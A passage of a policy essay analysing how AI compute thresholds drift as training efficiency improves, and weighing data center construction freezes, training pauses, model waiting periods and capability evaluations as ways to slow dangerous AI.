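Officials could raise the supercomputer limit when computers became faster, but the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 had no numerical limit to raise. Congress wanted to stop people from making digital copies of copies, yet the Act did not cover hard drives, where owners of MP3 players kept their music.

The court that exempted the Rio MP3 player in 1999 recognized that its decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act". Any manufacturer could now escape the royalties by having music pass through a computer first. The music industry proposed readings of the Act that would have covered the Rio, but the court rejected them as contrary to the Act's plain words. *The governance misspecification problem* suggests that the royalties might eventually have applied to the iPod if the definition had been broader.

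Congress used broader words in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" designed mainly to break the encryption on copyrighted works. One of its architects said it was aimed at "black boxes", physical gadgets like the ones people used to unscramble cable television. Those gadgets never arrived, because pirates used free software instead. The ban's broad wording covered the software too, so the law still applied after a change much like the one that ruined the 1992 Act. But the broad wording also led to more false alarms. Courts applied the ban to people who posted code, or merely links to code, which raised free-speech objections that Congress had not foreseen.

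### How quickly a compute threshold drifts

For AI we can put rough numbers on the drift. Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. If a developer needs *C* operations to train a model with some capability today, then after *t* years a developer needs only

$$C(t) = \frac{C}{g^{t}}$$

If *g* is 3, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now will take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in three years. A model with that capability would then fall below even the EU's threshold of 10^25.

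A legislature could allow for this by setting its threshold below the level that it considers dangerous. If it believes that danger begins at 10^26 operations and sets the threshold at 10^25, it has a tenfold margin. A margin of *m* lasts for

$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

years before the dangerous capability slips under the threshold.

| Yearly improvement (*g*) | How long a tenfold margin lasts | Operations needed in three years for what takes 10^26 now |
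|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 8.8 years | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| 1.7 | 4.3 years | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 1.7 years | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 1 year | 1.0 × 10^23 |

At *g* = 3, a hundredfold margin lasts 4.2 years, only twice as long as a tenfold margin, and it would cover many more harmless models from the start.

The cost of a given capability falls faster than the number of operations it requires, because each operation also gets cheaper. Suppose efficiency triples every year and a dollar buys 30 percent more operations. The cost then falls by a factor of 3 × 1.3, or 3.9, each year. At that rate, the capability produced by a $70 million training run, the 2024 estimate for 10^26 operations, would cost about $1.2 million three years later. Many more companies and some criminal groups could afford that.

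The laws of California and New York, which cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, already show a sign of this drift. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on the training of the company's Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to a Chinese news report on the post, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Anthropic still has duties under these laws if its largest models exceed the threshold. But the threshold, which was higher than any officially reported training run in mid-2024, now leaves out most of a leading developer's new models.

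### Estimates of the yearly improvement

Well-known estimates of *g* are close to 3, but they do not all measure the same thing. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train a model to a set level of performance had halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that *g* was about 4, up from the 1.68 his team published in 2020. Gundlach and colleagues estimated progress of about 3 times a year, but they measured the cost of *running* a model of a given quality. Distilling large models into small ones can lower that cost without making the large models cheaper to train.

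A 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, collects these estimates and argues that the first two are misleading. Its author has no experience training language models and admits to writing it quickly, so its numbers are rough. Its main argument is that some improvements save more compute the larger the model is. This argument comes from a second paper by Gundlach and colleagues, and it matters a great deal for compute limits.

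The biggest of these was the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design around 2018. Suppose, as an invented example, that a transformer needed a tenth as much compute as the older design at the scale of 2018 and a hundredth as much at the scale of 2025. Even if nobody had a new idea in between, Epoch AI's method would record a further tenfold improvement, or almost 40 percent a year, entirely from training larger models.

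The other large improvement was a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Developers had been making their models too big for their data. The mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and finding it took a long series of expensive runs. According to the essay, Gundlach and colleagues can explain all of Epoch AI's figure with improvements like these.

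The essay estimates that all other improvements to the core training method since 2018 have raised efficiency less than tenfold in total, or roughly 30 percent a year. The largest, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, may have doubled or tripled efficiency. Five other well-known changes together contributed less than a factor of 1.5. The estimate leaves out better training data, which the essay describes as very important, and techniques that let a model handle long documents.

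One comparison does include the data. Nanochat, a small model that anyone can train, matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train. Seven years later, nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less.

| Source of the saving | Suggested factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better training methods | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
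| Better data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

Only some of these factors would weaken a threshold that counts operations. Cheaper hardware and better use of it save money and time but don't reduce the number of operations. Better methods and data together reduced the operations needed by a factor of 40 in seven years, so *g* would be about 1.7 for an operation count. The cost fell faster, by a factor of about 2.5 a year. A tenfold margin would therefore last more than four years instead of two if the threshold counted operations rather than cost.

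A public contest suggests much faster progress. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train one small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. They have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold improvement in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. But they are tuning one small model for one type of machine, and the essay argues that such tuning has a limit, since a chip can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time. Developers also have to redo much of it whenever they change their chips or the size of their models.

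None of these figures fully captures improvements made after the main training run. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of capability and found that progress had sped up on three of them. The acceleration came with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, where a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. An estimate of *g* from one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another, including the kind the legislature is concerned about.

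### The acceleration of 2026

The formula also assumes that *g* is the same every year, and recent evidence makes that doubtful. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a private collection of its own code. OpenAI proposed log-perplexity as a basis for shared limits on AI development, and the figures are also the best public record of how one leading developer's training has improved.

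METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analyzed 13 of the models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year over the next nine months, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the progress of those nine months would have taken more than five years.

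This doesn't mean that *g* has risen sevenfold. A model's loss depends on both the number of training operations and how efficiently the developer uses them, and we can't tell from the loss alone which improved. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems doing the research.

A less dramatic explanation, from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its main training runs for two years. On this account, when OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, two years of accumulated research and unused computing power took effect at once. METR's two rates allow a rough check of how much this would explain. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.16 from early 2024 to November 2026, an average of about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the earlier rate.

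Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* supports part of this account. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although post-training made OpenAI's models much more capable. He also relays a suspicion that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces and the test data is small. He doubts that this explains the acceleration, and a two-year backlog seems a more likely cause of a sudden drop.

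Other evidence suggests that AI systems are speeding up research more than OpenAI's explanation implies. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR also found that Anthropic's models have improved on certain tasks about twice as fast this year as in earlier years. Its researchers estimate that the growing use of AI in research could account for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If algorithmic efficiency also began to improve twice as fast, a *g* of 3 would become 9, and a tenfold margin would last one year instead of two.

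OpenAI thinks a more abrupt change is possible. Its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics soon after their log-perplexity reached about 0.76, and it thinks a similar burst of advances in training methods could conceivably come as soon as 2027. It adds that AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does. A shortage of compute would hold back new methods if they have to be tested in large training runs, but not if an AI system can find them through reasoning and a few small tests.

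### Whether compute limits fail as efficiency improves

A limit on compute could remain useful even if efficiency now triples every year, because the limit would probably slow that improvement. A developer that could never train a large model would have gained less from the transformer and the 2022 correction, and might not have discovered the correction at all. If a new method cut the compute needed for a large model by a factor of ten but for a small one by a factor of two, a developer confined to small models would get only the twofold saving.

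This helps only a rule that keeps training runs small. The California and New York laws require reports but don't stop anyone from training a larger model, so researchers can keep making discoveries at any scale. The thresholds in those laws will drift as fast as the whole industry improves. A worldwide cap on training runs would probably slow its own drift, but researchers would still have the methods they already knew, and better data and distillation would continue to help small models.

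Whether a cap works also depends on whether the legislature cares about the *frontier*, meaning the most capable model that anyone can train, or the least compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Ansari reports that the compute used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, quadrupling each year. If efficiency also triples each year, the largest models' *effective compute* (operations multiplied by efficiency) grows 12-fold annually. The table compares this with the growth in effective compute under a hypothetical cap that everyone obeys and that stops the largest training runs from growing.

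| Invented case | Growth in the frontier's effective compute over three years | Operations needed by then for what takes 10^26 now |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, *g* = 3 | 1,728 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Cap, *g* stays at 3 | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Cap, *g* falls to 2 | 8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The cap greatly slows the frontier in both cases, even though capabilities grow much more slowly than effective compute. But unless it also slows the discovery of better methods, it doesn't change the minimum compute needed to reach a capability that already exists. A cap could therefore make sense for a government worried about automated AI research or about abilities that no model has yet. It would be a weak defense against criminals who want help making a weapon if existing models can already provide it. If such a model takes 10^26 operations today, a group limited to 10^24 would have to wait about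 four years with *g* at 3, and almost nine with *g* at 1.7.

The two purposes also call for moving a threshold in opposite directions. The EU would have to raise its threshold as the most advanced models grow, so that it still covers only models that match them. New York would have to lower its threshold to keep preventing deaths and damage as developers need less compute to build a model that can cause them. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. The Act lets the Commission update the number but includes no formula for doing so.

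Lowering a threshold year after year would soon make it cover the ordinary work of hundreds of companies and laboratories. The officials who ran the supercomputer controls faced the same difficulty. A computer of 10,000 MTOPS was as useful to a weapons designer in 2001 as in 1996, which was a reason to keep the limit where it was, but by 2001 an ordinary office server could exceed it.

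## Would a freeze on data center construction limit dangerous AI?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to stop AI data center construction nationwide, partly because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Congress has not passed their bill. But in 2026, New York and Texas halted some projects, dozens of communities voted to limit data centers, and several newly elected governors promised pauses. Most of these measures are meant to address electricity bills and water use, so any effect on dangerous AI would be incidental.

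### The federal bill

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* defines an AI data center in two ways. A site counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts, whatever it computes, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks (cabinets of computers) that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts. The House version, Ocasio-Cortez's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has the same provisions.

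The power test alone would miss some sites that could train a leading model. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a 20-megawatt site holds about 13,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in 225 days. The "at scale" test would probably cover such a site. The bill also treats connected or adjoining sites under common control as one data center, so a developer could not avoid the freeze by splitting a project into towers, as critics accused the builders in Amsterdam of doing.

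The definition covers a lot of harmless computing too. AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025, and Purser points out in Asterisk that ordinary cloud and business data centers can exceed 20 megawatts and 20 kilowatts per rack.

The bill is stricter than most freezes because it applies to "construction or upgrading" and allows neither to "commence or proceed". Builders would therefore have to stop work on half-finished projects. The definition of a data center includes its server racks, so replacing old racks with better ones would probably count as an upgrade. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so a freeze that covered only new buildings would let companies keep adding computing power inside the old ones.

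To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that meet certain conditions and expressly lift it. The laws would have to require the federal government to approve AI products before their release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share AI companies' wealth with the public. Future data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to provide union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them. These conditions can't bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting them.

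Only the first condition deals directly with dangerous capabilities, but a company could automate its own research with a model it never releases, and that model would not need approval. Loss of control could also happen before a release. The bill would require the energy secretary to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and finances, but would not require them to cover its chips or the models it trains.

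The bill would also ban exports of American chips and computers to AI data centers in any country without laws comparable to the ones that would end the moratorium. Probably no country has such laws, so the ban would at first cover nearly the whole world. This would make it much harder for developers to move abroad, since American companies design most AI chips. Purser objects that the ban would also make chip exports depend on American labor and environmental priorities that have nothing to do with AI safety.

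### Freezes in force and promised

New York was the first state to impose a freeze. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that halts new data centers needing more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals. The freeze lasts one year, according to *I wouldn't call it panic* (Long and Webb, 2026). When Hochul signed the order, data centers and other projects seeking to connect to the state's grid needed more than 12 gigawatts in total, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Earlier that year, Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause on data centers above 20 megawatts, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project in the town of Jay.

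In Texas, the grid operator stopped approving large new data center connections in August, and the environmental regulator stopped issuing permits in September. The regulator resumed its reviews on November 17. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium that would last until the legislature passes protections for Texans.

On November 3, voters across ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the measures that passed. Others were much weaker, and nine of the 41 were nonbinding. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, the most common approach was to cap power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and state law often protects projects that are already approved.

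Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) calculates that these states hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, including 88.4 in Texas, 21.9 in Ohio and 20.2 in Georgia. Another 56.7 gigawatts are already under construction nationwide, and the promised pauses would mostly not affect those projects.

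The 41 percent figure greatly overstates how much computing the pauses would prevent, because developers announce many more data centers than they build. In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), the energy research firm Rystad Energy expects developers to complete only 121 of the 300 gigawatts announced for 2027 through 2030, and only 16 percent of the capacity it expects still needs approval. It estimates that the pauses will delay between 1 and 3 gigawatts, depending on what Texas does. Ordinary construction delays have a larger effect than the pauses. If the pauses lasted another year, the country would have about 170 gigawatts of data centers at the end of 2029 instead of 177, and most of the missing capacity would arrive by the end of 2030.

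A promised freeze can also make developers hurry. Rystad Energy notes that some Texas developers now have a reason to apply early for the stormwater permits that would let them clear land before Hinojosa takes office.

### How well a freeze fits each aim

A construction freeze addresses concerns about *electricity prices* fairly well, at least for a while. Large new data centers increase demand on the local grid, and a freeze relieves that grid even if the projects move to another state. But a rule about who pays would address the problem more directly. A Senate bill would forbid utilities to charge ordinary customers for the power plants and grid upgrades needed for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to the Institute for Energy Research's *China, America's Chief Competitor in AI, Is Using Data Centers*. Virginia will require developers to commit to 14-year contracts and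 put up as much as $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt. Rystad Energy expects rules like Virginia's to have a more lasting effect than freezes, because such rules discourage speculative projects.

How well a freeze targets *water* use depends on its threshold. Two data centers with the same power supply can use very different amounts of water, depending on their cooling and the climate. The federal bill's test for liquid cooling doesn't solve this, because a system can recirculate the same liquid and consume little water. One of the Kansas measures uses a better proxy by banning data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports.

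A freeze is poorly suited to protecting jobs from AI. Whether AI displaces an office worker depends on what existing models can do and whether the employer uses them, and existing data centers can run those models. Scarcer computing might raise the price of AI and slow its adoption somewhat, but the freeze would also put construction workers out of work immediately.

The effect of a freeze on *catastrophic risk* depends on the particular danger. A freeze might slow automated AI research and delay capabilities that need larger training runs than today's data centers allow, but it would hardly affect a small biological model. The sponsors have catastrophic risk in mind. In their findings, they quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent.

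Most of the voters and officials behind the state and local freezes had reasons other than limiting dangerous AI. An organizer in Florida told Capital B that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he knocked on a door (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). New York's order concerns the grid and the environment, and a pause can address both without changing what any AI system can do. The votes are therefore good evidence that people oppose data centers near their homes, but weak evidence that they want to stop AI research.

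### What would continue during a freeze

An AI system's capability comes from several layers, and a freeze on data center construction mainly affects the lower ones. The main training run is the lowest layer, followed by post-training. Inference compute and the software around the model, often called *agent software*, are above these. Users add another layer by supplying instructions and reference material. The top layer consists of databases and online services that people redesign so that AI systems can use them easily.

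The upper layers, such as agent software, consist mostly of text and ordinary code. A programmer can improve agent software on a laptop and test it with a small amount of rented computing. Suppose a model writes working attack code on half of its attempts, each attempt is independent, and a simple program can tell whether the code works. Letting the same model try twice raises the chance of getting working code to 75 percent, and a third try raises it to 87.5 percent, with no new computing beyond the two extra attempts.

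A freeze would slightly slow improvements to the software built around AI models, since developers need inference compute to compare many versions of it. The first improvements to instructions or agent software may be the largest, and large teams of cooperating agents may not work well until the underlying models improve. This software would probably keep improving during a freeze, but the gains might not make up for the loss of larger models.

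In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that post-training alone may be enough to turn developers' existing models into a system that fully automates AI research. If they are right, a freeze could still leave developers with all the data centers they need to automate AI research, the danger that depends most on computing.

Under a freeze, existing data centers would keep running, and companies could shift some of their computing from serving customers to research without building anything new. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore proposes limiting the share of computing that companies use to improve their models, instead of limiting construction.

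Better training methods would let developers get more from the data centers they already had. Developers could also build abroad, as they did near Singapore during its pause on new data centers. The state freezes do not prevent building abroad. The federal export clause would, if officials could enforce it better than they enforce the existing chip controls.

### How much a halt in computing would delay AI

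Earlier in 2026, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate what would happen if the computing available for training and experiments stopped growing. The researcher estimated when an *automated coder* would arrive and how long it would then take to reach *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the arrival of an automated coder as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

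| When computing stops growing | Automated coder | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

Stopping in 2027 delays automated coding by about nine years, while stopping in 2029 delays it by only one. To see why, we need the model's rule for how computing affects research. Based partly on interviews and surveys, it assumes that ten times as much computing for experiments gives 2.5 times as much research effort. For other amounts, this means

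$$\frac{\text{new effort}}{\text{old effort}} = \left(\frac{\text{new compute}}{\text{old compute}}\right)^{\log_{10} 2.5} \approx \left(\frac{\text{new compute}}{\text{old compute}}\right)^{0.4}$$

If a developer loses half its computing power, its research effort falls to about 76 percent (0.5^0.4) of its earlier level. If it loses 90 percent, its research effort falls to about 40 percent. Research effort falls less than computing power because researchers can drop their least promising experiments first and run others at a smaller scale.

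A halt in growth takes no existing computers away, so it has no effect on the first day and most of its effect comes in later years. Suppose computing would otherwise have doubled every year. After one year, a developer has half the computing it would have had, and its research effort is at 76 percent of the level it would have reached. That figure falls to 58 percent after two years and 44 percent after three.

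In the model, a halt at the start of 2027 begins more than three years before automated coding would otherwise arrive, while a halt in 2029 begins little more than one year before. Developers also keep building during the two years between those dates. The researcher estimated that computing power for experiments was tripling each year and would still be doubling in 2030, so a developer that stopped in 2029 would have four to nine times as much as one that stopped in 2027.

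The 2027 halt slows progress roughly fourfold because it prevents larger training runs and, on average, cuts the pace of research on better methods by about half. If larger runs and better methods would each have supplied half of all progress, losing the first and halving the second leaves a quarter of the original pace.

Newer forecasts are earlier than the 2030 baseline. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted in November that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027. This is a later milestone than automated coding, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

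On that forecast, a halt at the start of 2027 would come as late in the process as the 2029 halt did in the earlier estimate, so it might delay automated coding by about a year or less rather than nine years. This is an inference from two runs of a model that has already proved unreliable. Less than three months before the November forecast, even the most aggressive version of the model put the chance of the acceleration that METR reported below 4 percent.

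The November forecast is uncertain. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report and many outsiders dispute the premises behind such predictions. If automated research is five years away, a halt in 2027 would have much more time to take effect.

A late halt would still slow progress after coding is automated. Once AI systems do most of the coding, experiments become the main constraint, and a shortage of computing power slows them. In the 2029 case, the period between automated coding and superintelligence lasts about four years instead of 1.3. People worried about loss of control would value this extra time highly, because they could use it to study very capable systems before those systems built their successors.

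### Halting construction instead of computing

The model assumes that the developers' computing stops growing completely and permanently. A state freeze on new data centers is much weaker, because it usually spares projects under construction, lets owners install better chips in existing buildings and lasts only a year or two. The federal bill is closer to the model's assumption because it would stop unfinished projects and probably upgrades too.

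We can roughly estimate the difference by applying the model's rule to Rystad Energy's forecast. The forecast implies that the United States will have about 80 gigawatts of data centers at the end of 2026 if half of the growth Rystad expects in 2029 and 2030 comes in 2029.

| Case | US capacity at the end of 2029 | Share of capacity without a freeze | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 177 gigawatts | 100% | 100% |
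| State pauses that last another year | 170 gigawatts | 96% | 98% |
| All US construction stops at the start of 2027 | About 80 gigawatts | 45% | 73% |

The state pauses would hardly change research effort, while a national halt would reduce it by about a quarter. These estimates assume that computing for research changes in proportion to total capacity. The national halt could have a larger effect, because the data centers it blocked would have held the newest chips. Either freeze could have a smaller effect if companies shifted computing from customers to research or built data centers abroad.

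A freeze can also be compared with the short pauses that AI companies might impose on themselves. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Yet Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

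A six-week pause could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival. However, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued in the meantime and would make up for some of the delay. Anthropic will start the training run later, but with better methods.

Amodei also proposed a *waiting period*, during which a company could not use a new model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effects, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also gives estimates.

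| Measure | Milestone | Modeled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
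| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement does not confirm that the model is right. In that model, a two-week wait has a larger effect than a six-week postponement because it applies to every new AI model and so slows the cycle in which each one helps to build the next. A year-long construction freeze is much longer than either, but it too leaves researchers free to keep working.

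### The case for a freeze

A freeze is easier to verify than almost any other restriction on AI. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post about Anthropic's six-week delay, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for training or will see when it begins. But anyone can see whether a large data center is being built, even in another country.

Data center construction could be a useful subject for a treaty. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree to limit how many gigawatts of data centers each may add. It argues that AI systems could improve themselves quickly only with huge additions of computing power, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay. Because the agreement would cover both countries with the leading developers, it would solve much of the problem of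 construction moving from one to the other. It would not restrict better methods or existing data centers.

Supporters also value the delay itself. If researchers don't yet know how to control very capable systems, even one extra year gives them more time to learn and governments more time to prepare. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely could reasonably favor a freeze that only postpones it. But Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China. The state pauses fall far short of that.

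A freeze might matter most as a signal. If Congress passed one because of catastrophic risk, it would show other governments that the United States was willing to give up something valuable, which might help start negotiations. It could also discourage people from working on the most dangerous systems and make it easier to pass further restrictions. A freeze passed to hold down electricity bills would send a much weaker signal, since other governments would have no reason to think that Congress was worried about AI itself.

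A reader of Purser's essay defends the federal bill as coalition building. The bill puts AI risk beside electricity prices and jobs, so people drawn by one problem hear about the others from a politician who takes their concerns seriously. The movement for more housing grew similarly, by bringing together developers, renters, libertarians and socialists. This strategy could work even if the bill fails or is poorly designed, but its success would depend on whether later versions dealt more directly with dangerous AI.

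### The case against a freeze

One objection is that if developers keep finding better methods during a freeze but cannot use them fully, their models may improve very quickly when the freeze ends. Researchers call this an *overhang*. Someone might also steal the unused methods in the meantime.

The size of the overhang depends on the kind of limit. Under a cap on model capability, developers would have to set aside every method that would take them over it. A construction freeze would leave fewer methods unused, because developers could apply new ones immediately in their existing data centers. The overhang would consist mainly of methods that help only in very large training runs, along with chips, power plants and building sites that companies had prepared while they waited. Since data centers take years to build, much of this progress would arrive gradually after the freeze ended, but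 a company with a warehouse full of chips and a nearly finished building could move much faster.

Larsen and colleagues reasonably argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterward does more damage than the extra time did good. If a two-year freeze led to better safety methods, a quick recovery might be worth accepting. If nobody used the two years, the country would face the same systems later, with less time to react as they arrived. A government can also make the recovery less sudden by lifting the limit gradually.

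Purser objects that a moratorium led by progressives could make AI safety look like a left-wing cause when it needs support from both parties. Later proposals to regulate AI might then fail because Republicans associate them with opposition to construction. The Institute for Progress (IFP) favors some preparation for slowing AI, partly because public anger at disruption from AI might otherwise lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on data centers.

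Opposition to data centers need not be limited to the left. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, started that state's halt, and Capital B reports that most Republicans oppose new data centers in their communities. But these Republicans are objecting to local effects, and it is uncertain whether they would support a national limit on AI.

A freeze could also reduce US influence over the data centers that moved abroad and over the chip market, since the export clause would push foreign buyers toward chips made in China. The American lead over China might shrink less than critics expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on computing would eliminate part of that lead but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing as the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its computing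 falls back by less than that share suggests. The American models available for Chinese developers to copy would also be less advanced.

A freeze would make existing data centers more valuable. The National Law Review article notes that their owners would face less new competition and might be able to charge higher rents. A freeze could therefore strengthen the large AI companies that already have the most computing power, while newcomers would struggle to find any.

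Purser asks what Congress would do with the time a pause would provide. A pause can delay better rules as well as data centers. Burns (2026) reports in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* that New York has put aside a bill requiring large data centers to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. Unlike the pause, the bill could have applied to existing sites. In New Mexico, the governor-elect has promised to halt large projects on her first day in office. One of the legislators drafting permanent rules there told KRWG that writing the detailed regulations could take 18 to 24 months (*New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*). The rules under discussion deal with energy, water and hiring, so they will not limit what an AI system can do, even if the state finishes them before its pause ends.

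## Rules aimed closer to the capability

A freeze on construction restricts an early step toward a dangerous capability. A government could instead test what AI models can do, limit how well they predict text, delay their use in AI research, regulate the companies that build them, or make those companies pay for any harm. Most of these rules act closer to the danger than a freeze does, but each still relies on a proxy: a test score, a measure of prediction, a number of days, a company's budget, or a court's view of what counts as careless.

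### Turning a capability into a test

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, and developers and governments use the results as evidence of whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring such tests. Government agencies or licensed companies would test the most advanced models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators could then block the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he has not proposed specific thresholds. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes his similar idea for a system of checkpoints, in which a developer whose model reached a defined capability would need evidence of specific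 safety properties before going further.

OpenAI already applies capability thresholds to itself. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI judged both GPT-6.2 models to meet its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks and its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The larger model, Astra, is also the first OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for helping to improve AI. OpenAI released both models with stronger safeguards, so a model that crosses a capability threshold does not have to be banned.

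A threshold such as "gives real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon" is not yet a test. Evaluators have to decide who counts as a novice, what the novice could do without the model, and how much improvement counts as real help. They also need safe tasks that resemble the dangerous one, because they can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. One simple measure of the help, often called *uplift*, is a ratio:

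$$\text{uplift} = \frac{\text{chance of success with the model}}{\text{chance of success without it}}$$

A government cannot choose a threshold from the ratio alone. Suppose 1,000 people try to make a weapon and one in 1,000 would succeed without AI. An uplift of 1.4 raises the expected number of successes from 1 to 1.4, which is a serious increase. If only one in 100,000 would succeed without AI, the same uplift raises the expected number from 0.01 to 0.014.

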